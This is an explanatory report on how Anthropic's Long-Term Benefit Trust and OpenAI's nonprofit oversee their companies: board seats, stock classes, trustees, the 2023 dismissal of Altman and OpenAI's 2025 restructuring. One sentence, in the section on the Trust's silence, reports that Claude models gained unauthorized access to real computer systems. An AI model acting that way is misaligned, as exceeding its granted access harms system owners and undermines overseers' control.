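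The Journal may have had two narrower powers in mind. The earlier charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes this was meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. That could be valuable, but it did not let the Trust veto the action. The same charter required the Trust's consent before the company could convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. This was a veto, but it protected the Trust's own position and did not apply to releases.

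It is less clear who inside the company must approve the release of a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, could not recall seeing an "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board. The board can insist on deciding, because Delaware law gives it authority over the whole business. But if the directors leave releases to management and nobody alerts them, the Trust's majority may never get to vote on them.

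The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the Trust's side. They are best placed to bring a doubtful release to the full board. The Trust's influence on a particular model therefore depends on the committee learning of the danger in time, the board taking up the question, and at least four directors voting for delay.

### What happens when the founders and the Trust agree or disagree

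Suppose that tests show a new model could help criminals attack power grids, and that holding it back for six months would cost several billion dollars.

The structure does most for safety when the founders and the Trust both want to wait, because investors can then do very little. Even if every other Class A holder voted for rival candidates at the next annual meeting, the founders would outvote them for the three seats open to the general vote, and the Trust would keep its four. The investors could sell their stock or try to sue, but a court would be reluctant to interfere with an informed and disinterested board.

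Suppose the founders want to release the model and the Trust wants to wait. If the board is full and all four of the Trust's directors vote for delay, they win four to three. They could also dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not remove them for it.

If the designated director sides with the founders, the board votes four to three for release. The Trust can try to remove that director without cause, but the nominating committee can refuse and call an employee vote. The director stays if the employees vote against removal. If they support the Trust, the seat becomes vacant and the board is split three to three, with the chief executive perhaps holding the casting vote. The Trust must then fill the seat, and the committee can refuse its candidate and call a second employee vote. Anthropic could release the model long before this process ended.

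But if Hastings, say, were not the designated director and sided with the founders, the Trust could replace him without asking the committee or the employees. So the Trust's strength in a dispute depends on which of its directors disagrees with it. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust is right if the dispute depends on the designated seat, but they have no such power over the other three seats.

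The founders might also be the more cautious side, and Class F protects them much less from the Trust than from investors. If the Trust's four directors voted to release a model that the founders thought too dangerous, the founders could not block it with their 50.1%, because stockholders do not vote on releases. They would have to persuade a director, or resist as managers and risk dismissal.

Once most of the founders have left and their share is gone, Class A holders would control the three general seats, and the Trust would still elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company then.

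The board would also become staggered, according to KSL, with directors split into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at one meeting. If the three general seats were in different groups, someone who had bought every Class A share would need three annual elections to win them all, and the board would still have four directors from the Trust. Delaware law also lets stockholders remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

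Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic wants its directors to be less responsive to stockholders, and has long warned that authoritarian governments or other malicious actors might get control of powerful AI. But a staggered board would give the same protection to directors who had stopped caring about safety.

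### Should the founders have this much control?

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters story, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Public investors can change their minds quickly, and some would object to a costly delay. The public benefit statute protects directors when such investors sue, but it does not stop the investors from voting them out. The founders' share prevents this for three of the board seats.

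Without supervoting shares, the founders' combined stake would have given them little voting power after the IPO, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, each founder owns roughly 1.4% and all seven together own about 10%. The heads of Meta and Snap have extra votes for similar reasons.

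Such arrangements are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not hurt investors, although founders of the most promising companies may simply be best able to demand it. Ritter did not measure safety, so his findings are not evidence about it.

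The argument from investor pressure is weaker at Anthropic than at Meta, because the Trust already elected a majority of the board. Even without Class F, public investors could have won only three of the seven seats, too few to control the board. They would have had more say over stockholder proposals and the sale of the company, and three hostile directors could have made management's work harder. Class F therefore does more to strengthen the founders inside the company than to keep investors from controlling it.

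The main objection is that this leaves a great deal of power with very few people. Four of the seven founders can decide every general vote while together owning less than 6% of the company. After they have given away 80% of their stock, they will own little more than 1%. Two of the seven are siblings who hold the company's top two jobs, and the founders' share elects them to the board that is supposed to supervise them. Popular AI warns that this small group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

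The founders also have a lot of money at stake, unlike the trustees. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The pledge to give most of it away reduces the temptation to put profit first, but a founder who kept 20% would still have $4 billion.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to hold the votes, and that people who founded a company because they feared the technology are a better choice than investment funds. This is plausible for the present founders, but it depends on their staying cautious as competition grows. If they became reckless, the same votes would protect them, and the Trust would be the only body within the company that could overrule them.

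How well the Trust would work depends on its trustees. Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped to select the first trustees. Their involvement may have given the Trust people who believe in the mission, but it also raises doubts about how independent of the founders those trustees were. Mowshowitz worries instead that the Trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees might act firmly against a dishonest chief executive but still defer to one who was honestly wrong about a model's dangers.

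## What has Anthropic's trust done with its powers?

Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed four directors and replaced all but one of its original trustees. In April 2026 its appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board. One of them resigned the next month, and the Trust had not filled the seat by late October. It is not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed management.

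### A trust without beneficiaries

The idea for the Trust is almost as old as Anthropic. Investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The result was the Trust, which received its Class T stock when the company closed a funding round in 2023.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware allows for pursuing an aim rather than benefiting particular people. It has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce its terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.

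The Trust's purpose matches Anthropic's own. Trustees must use their powers to see that the company strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. They are not instructed to put safety first, so a trustee who approved a risky but very profitable release could be acting within the Trust's purpose.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors, though they must consult the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, and the company pays them only for their time. Each serves a one-year term, so the other trustees decide each year whether to keep them. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who does little, but also one who has become difficult.

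### Slow appointments to the board

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The charter in force in 2024 set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company later expanded the board to seven directors and let the Trust elect four of them.

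| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent, a data-software company | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in Donald Trump's first term | February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | |

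The Trust probably could have elected a board majority much earlier. Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board recorded the $6 billion milestone promptly, the Trust gained the right to elect a majority by July 2025 at the latest. At that point it had appointed only Kreps and Hastings.

Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed whether the company had kept its promises about the Trust, dates this to April 14, 2026. The majority came more than a year before the charter's deadline but lasted less than seven weeks. Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust elects a majority, as promised.

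loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. Such conflicts may become harder to avoid as Anthropic sells to, and competes with, more of the software industry, which could partly explain why the Trust took so long to find a successor.

The delay left the Trust without a majority for a few months, and the Trust may also have lost the power to fill the empty seat alone. The charter that loops read in early October gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, so the Trust could probably have filled the seat alone at any time over the summer. It lost that power if the seat is the "designated" one, which has been subject to the employee check since the listing.

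Outsiders have had trouble telling who appointed which directors. When Liddell joined the board, Anthropic did not mention the Trust in its announcement, and loops had to work out by elimination that the Trust had chosen him. The April announcement confirms this, since the Trust's appointees could not have been a majority of the seven directors without him.

### The trustees

| Trustee | Background | In office |
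|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | From 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
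| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | From June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge, then president of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | From October 2026 |

The Trust should have five members, but by late October 2026 it had been short of that number for almost three years. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust took about 18 months to make its first replacement. It made all four of its board appointments when only three trustees were in office, so the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors has rested with even fewer people than its designers intended.

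The most recent vacancy raises a question about independence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work on the Trust. But trustees own no stock so that they won't benefit from pleasing the company, and a senior job there afterwards could reward them for doing so. A required waiting period between the two roles would reduce the temptation.

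### Has the Trust lost its safety specialists?

Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, fits its current membership. Fontaine's field is national security, Bernanke's is economics, Shah's is global health and Stubbs's is physics, and none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

Even among the original trustees, only Christiano worked on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Matheny had long experience of the security risks of new technology. Bahl and Shah ran global health charities, and Robinson came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Christiano and Matheny were the Trust's only specialists, and both had left by April 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September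 2026.

The stated reasons for choosing trustees have changed too. In 2023 Anthropic said it had looked for people with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". When Bernanke joined, Anthropic quoted Shah, who praised his record of "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called that the standard for trustees. Yet Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise intended for trustees, in the same words as three years earlier.

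The directors the Trust appointed are also generalists. Narasimhan has the most relevant experience. He oversaw the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them. Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker who specialized in AI governance, left the board in 2024.

There is a good case for choosing generalists. Trustees choose directors and decide whether they are doing their job, which takes judgment about people and a willingness to displease them, not skill at testing models. Bernanke has run an institution in a crisis, and Stubbs has defended a result that contradicted what most of his field believed. AI also affects much more than computer security. Anthropic explained Fontaine's appointment by citing the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk, and economic disruption is among the main effects the company thinks its technology may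 have.

The founders justified the Trust by pointing to extreme events. For example, they said it could make sure leaders carefully check new models for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. A trustee without technical knowledge can't easily tell a careful check from a superficial one, and if the directors lack that knowledge too, both groups depend on explanations from the staff they are supposed to supervise. One experienced safety researcher among the five trustees would help a good deal, since the others could ask that person whether management's account made sense. In October 2026, the Trust had an empty seat that such a researcher could fill.

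### Advice, information and warnings

Anthropic says that trustees, besides choosing directors, advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly about AI's risks and its effects on society. Bernanke was also to contribute to the company's economic research. That may make him better informed, but it involves him in work he is meant to oversee from a distance. The Trust also provided a closing commentary for the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report.

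Trustees need to know what is happening inside the company to use their powers well. Morley and colleagues describe the trustees' broad right to request information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The resources could include help from technical experts, which would partly make up for the trustees' lack of specialist knowledge. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or when a request would take clearly unreasonable effort.

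The customer exception might let the company withhold the facts trustees most need in a serious case, such as how a military client is using a model. The right to request information is also less useful when trustees don't know that anything is wrong, because they can't ask to see a worrying test result they have never heard about.

Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions, but the notice can be short. Under the charter as it stood in 2024, the Trust would get five calendar days' notice of a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. In that time, trustees could call the directors they had appointed and perhaps dismiss one, but they would struggle to find a replacement because their past appointments took months.

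thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, a blog post about Anthropic's plans to go public, lists a further power: to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. That would give the trustees a technical opinion independent of management. Anthropic did not mention it when describing the trustees' work in its announcements of Cuéllar's and Bernanke's appointments, so the claim needs better support.

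### What the Trust's silence can show

No dispute between the Trust and management has become public. Former trustees have spoken warmly of the company. Anthropic (2026) quoted Bahl as impressed by how seriously its leaders approached safety, and Robinson as grateful that it remained in the hands of people who cared about its mission. Both statements come from a company press release, where criticism would be surprising.

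Anthropic never planned for the Trust to oppose it publicly. In 2023 the company did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Trustees who can replace directors also have good reason to raise objections privately first, because a public dispute could damage the company and make executives less candid with them.

This makes it hard to learn much from the trustees' silence. Suppose an observer thinks the trustees are equally likely to be vigilant or passive. Vigilant trustees have a 10% chance of going public with a dispute in any year, and passive ones never do. The chance that vigilant trustees stay quiet for three years is then 0.9³, or about 73%. After three quiet years, the observer should think there is about a 42% chance that the trustees are vigilant, down from 50%. If vigilant trustees had a 40% chance of going public each year, that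 figure would fall to about 18%. Silence is therefore weak evidence of passivity unless there were disputes that vigilant trustees would have made public.

The trustees certainly had reason to ask management hard questions. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later described changes it had made to its alignment and security work. The trustees may have demanded those changes or only heard about them. It is equally unclear whether the Trust's advice played any part in management's more cautious decisions, such as the delay in training that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026.

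The vacant seats are better evidence because trustees have no need to fill board seats in secret. A vigilant Trust would want to keep its majority, especially in the months before a listing that would add new checks on its choices. The five-month gap after Kreps resigned therefore counts against the Trust, though the trustees may simply have struggled to find a suitable director.

Outsiders should now find it easier to see when the Trust replaces a director, because a listed American company generally has to report a director's appointment or departure within four business days. The Trust's advice to management can still stay private.

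### The dispute over the secret agreement

For its first three years, the Trust operated under an agreement that the public could not read. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 article from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that outsiders therefore had no good reason to believe in its power. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large it had to be or who held the votes. Outsiders could not rule out that a few big investors were able to abolish the Trust.

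The argument applies even if stockholders never use that power. If trustees knew that Anthropic's main investors could abolish the Trust, they might avoid any decision that those investors strongly opposed. The Trust would then look independent only because its trustees had never made a decision that might lead investors to abolish it.

Anthropic had already explained that it wanted an override because the Trust was an experiment, and experiments like it are rarely right on the first try. The required supermajority would also grow as the Trust gained power, making the override harder to use when more was at stake. This is a reasonable defense of having an override, and investors would probably have demanded one anyway. But nobody could judge how easy the override was to use without seeing its terms.

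Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware later in 2024, and it specified the votes needed to change its provisions on the Trust. The trust agreement remained secret, so it might still have given stockholders an easier way to change the Trust. Some people were also suspicious of the stockholders' right to enforce the agreement. That right is probably harmless, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its terms, so someone else has to, and an enforcer should be able to act only when trustees break them.

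The dispute continued in 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. In early October, loops pointed out that the Trust also seemed to be party to an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which might restrict how it chooses directors.

On October 26, Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its stock-market filing. Rijo, who went through the 33 exhibits, also lists an agreement among the founders and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced the voting agreement, since companies commonly end such agreements among private investors when they go public.

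Now that the trust agreement is public, the part of the 2024 argument that rested on secrecy no longer applies. Anyone can check the trustees' powers in the agreement, though Anthropic waited until less than four weeks before its shares began trading to publish it. The concern about stockholders' power remains, but in a different form. Stokel-Walker found that altering the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, which makes it less likely that a few investors could abolish the Trust on their own. Amazon and Google, the sort of investors critics had in mind, mainly hold non-voting stock. Anthropic's founders and employees are now the people best placed to frustrate the Trust.

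## Why did the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive not last?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have never publicly confronted the company's management, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor or employee could overrule them. But almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the company's main source of money and computing power, offered them jobs. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

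### The structure in 2023

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investment and pay its rising research costs. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's history of the company, explains that the subsidiary limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of any duty to make a profit.

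The limits on returns were generous. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), a report from the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, states that Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. (The jury rejected the suit, but the trial produced many internal documents and sworn accounts of the dismissal.) Microsoft's limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so four increases would have taken it to about $191 billion. OpenAI had to earn $275 billion before everyone reached their limits. The nonprofit's fixed share of that sum was $6.08 billion, or about 2%, though it would also get any profit left after that.

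Caps this high affect investors only if the company becomes enormously profitable. In a crisis, they do not reassure investors who are worried about losing their original investment.

Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors, acting as the nonprofit's members, could remove another director by signing a document, without a meeting, advance notice or a stated cause. If those rules still applied in 2023, they explain how the board could act in secret. Four of the six directors could have removed the other two, Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair. Those four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. A special board meeting would have required giving Altman at least 48 hours' notice.

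### From dismissal to return

The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), they signed the dismissal on November 16. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

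Altman found out the next day on a video call. He later testified that he had told the board this was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). The board said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made its work harder, but it gave no examples. Brockman quit that afternoon, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures by the evening, including the director of research.

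Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to Murati and her team, but it was already preparing privately for a collapse. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning of the dismissal, and by Saturday, November 18, his lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave.

That weekend, the board considered rescuing OpenAI through a merger with Anthropic, but the talks soon ended. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more open to the merger than he was. Toner disputes his account, according to Marketing AI Institute.

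On Sunday the directors announced they stood by their decision. But Murati had already moved to rehire Altman, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Employees responded with a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. By Field's count, the letter eventually had more than 750 signatures, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) puts the staff at about 770.

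On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman did not get his seat back until March 2024.

Nadella has acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. Both accounts can be true, since the old board kept its legal power to choose its successors but needed a list Microsoft would accept. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience,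 as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

### What the review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement had given its real reasons. The directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns, and that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

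The firm added that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This matters less than it might seem, because the 2016 bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause, whether or not the officer's conduct required it.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, both got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution about the findings that favor him. But the review also cleared the old directors of acting improperly, and OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying they had acted in good faith.

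### Was safety involved?

Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman had "no one single cause". She described a pattern in his behavior that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denies that he was dishonest and says there were misunderstandings.

Some of the complaints did concern safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).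 Sutskever thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

The evidence behind these complaints was uneven. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo with many screenshots from Murati. He later admitted that he had heard about the skipped safety review only from her and did not know whether the model had gone through it after all. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to the other executives his memo named as witnesses. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related".

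It seems that no particular model prompted the dismissal. But the directors thought they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, and that is a safety problem for a board that gets most of its information from the chief executive. McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors, worked only if management kept the board informed, and that she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

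### What the board could not control

The directors' legal powers let them dismiss Altman and replace him, first with Murati and then with Shear. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were still a majority of the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

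The directors could not make anyone work for them, and they had no separate organization to rely on. Nadella knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. The directors therefore depended on the company's executives to carry out a decision that most of those executives opposed.

Many employees had stakes in the for-profit company, and a planned sale, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, would have let them cash in some of their shares. If the company had collapsed, they would have lost that money. One employee testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and Sutskever estimated his own at about $7 billion. These are 2026 values, so they overstate what people stood to lose in 2023.

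Money was probably not employees' only motive for signing the letter. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, said he signed to save the company from destruction. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Signing was also fairly safe, since Microsoft had promised jobs and so many colleagues were signing too. After the crisis, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The letter is therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than of how many would have left.

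**Dependence on Microsoft.** Microsoft could give OpenAI's staff somewhere to continue their work. Google or Musk's xAI could have offered them jobs, but Microsoft also had the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's existing technology. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella says that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage". There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power.

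The board said little about its reasons for the dismissal. Nadella said he could not get a clear explanation from the directors. Employees had only the short public statement, while Altman's supporters gave their side of the story all weekend. The board may have found it hard to publish its evidence, since much of it came from Murati, who did not tell her team about her part in the decision. Toner complained that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize how much her own position would influence the outcome. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner also said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

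A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, but not necessarily Murati, who had received one from the directors. On Sunday night she texted Altman that they had taken her through "all the reasons", and she continued to work for his return.

### Why directors loyal to the mission might still give in

According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement about the nonprofit's purpose, because its directors had to serve humanity's interests in AI and the company was only a means to that end.

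Microsoft's offer undermined this argument. If OpenAI collapsed, the same people could build the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no control over them. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

To use invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI is worth 100 to the mission without Altman if its staff stay, 40 with Altman and a new board, and nothing if its staff leave. If there is a 30% chance that the staff will leave, holding out is worth 70 on average, so the directors should hold out. If the job offer raises that chance to 80%, holding out is worth only 20, so they should settle. They could reach this conclusion without caring about investors' money.

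The settlement still left the nonprofit in control. One of the four directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, Altman and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review.

### Would a better prepared board have succeeded?

Stokel-Walker concludes from the episode that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. On this view, a charter can give a board the power to dismiss a chief executive, but the people with the money and the skills decide whether the dismissal lasts. WilmerHale's findings suggest a less gloomy explanation, that inexperienced directors carried out a hasty dismissal badly. These two readings predict different results for a board that prepares properly:

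| Preparation | If money and staff decide | If poor execution was the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publish specific evidence on the first day | Most staff still want the chief executive back | Many staff accept the decision |
| Secure the successor's support first | The successor gives way when staff revolt | Staff have a leader to stay with |
| Warn the main supplier | It uses the time to prepare a rival offer | It supports the successor and calms customers |
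| Act over a clearly dangerous model | A costly delay makes the revolt worse | Staff worried about safety side with the board |

Murati's behavior fits the first reading better, since she knew the board's reasons and still opposed it. Microsoft's initial support for her fits the second, because it suggests that Microsoft might have accepted a successor who wanted the job and could keep the staff. But the board appointed Murati without being sure that she would defend its decision.

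Preparation would also have risked alerting Altman. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A full inquiry would have needed more witnesses, and a warning to Microsoft might have reached Altman within hours. The board could have reduced this risk by hiring outside lawyers to gather evidence quietly and finding a committed successor before it told anyone else.

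Those steps would probably have improved the board's chances, but Microsoft could still have hired the staff. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed several suppliers of computing power and a contract that made it harder for one investor to continue the work alone. A board has to arrange these years before a crisis, when the chief executive is usually negotiating the contracts.

No one has tested whether a dismissal over a dangerous model would last. It would give employees a clearer reason to support the board than a complaint about candor did, but it might also threaten the value of their shares. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal under OpenAI's new directors, who she thought were pressing the company harder for returns.

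## What safety powers were written into OpenAI's 2025 structure?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal control of the company through the crisis of 2023. A year later, OpenAI proposed to remove most of that control, but it changed course after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can choose and dismiss the directors of OpenAI Group, veto changes to its own rights, and, through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), stop the release of a model.

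The charter secures the Foundation's vetoes and its power over directors. The power to stop a release is less secure because it rests on unpublished documents and OpenAI's promises to the two states.

### From giving up control to keeping it

News broke in September 2024 that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI announced the plan that December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

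OpenAI could not easily do this without the cooperation of Delaware and California. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Either could have gone to court over a deal that shortchanged the nonprofit or abandoned its purpose. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, investigated both the original plan and its replacement, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

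In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a takeover by Elon Musk. The Financial Times had reported in February, in an article that Not For Private Gain cites, that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against one.

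Not For Private Gain argued that keeping control of appointments was not enough and that the charter should also put the mission first. Later that year, OpenAI promised that its charter and governance would ensure safety decisions were "guided by" the mission. The final mission-only clause is stricter than that promise.

OpenAI signed the memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California on October 27, 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI Group's charter took effect that morning. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the MOU and the Delaware statement.

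### Choosing and dismissing directors

Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, under item 2 of the California Attorney General's MOU. The Foundation can also remove them. Class N is probably a single share, because Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock.

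Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in the company and still control the board.

The Foundation can dismiss directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, Article V of the charter also lets stockholders do so by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The stockholder vote is a concession to investors, because under Delaware's default rule only the Foundation could have removed its appointees without cause.

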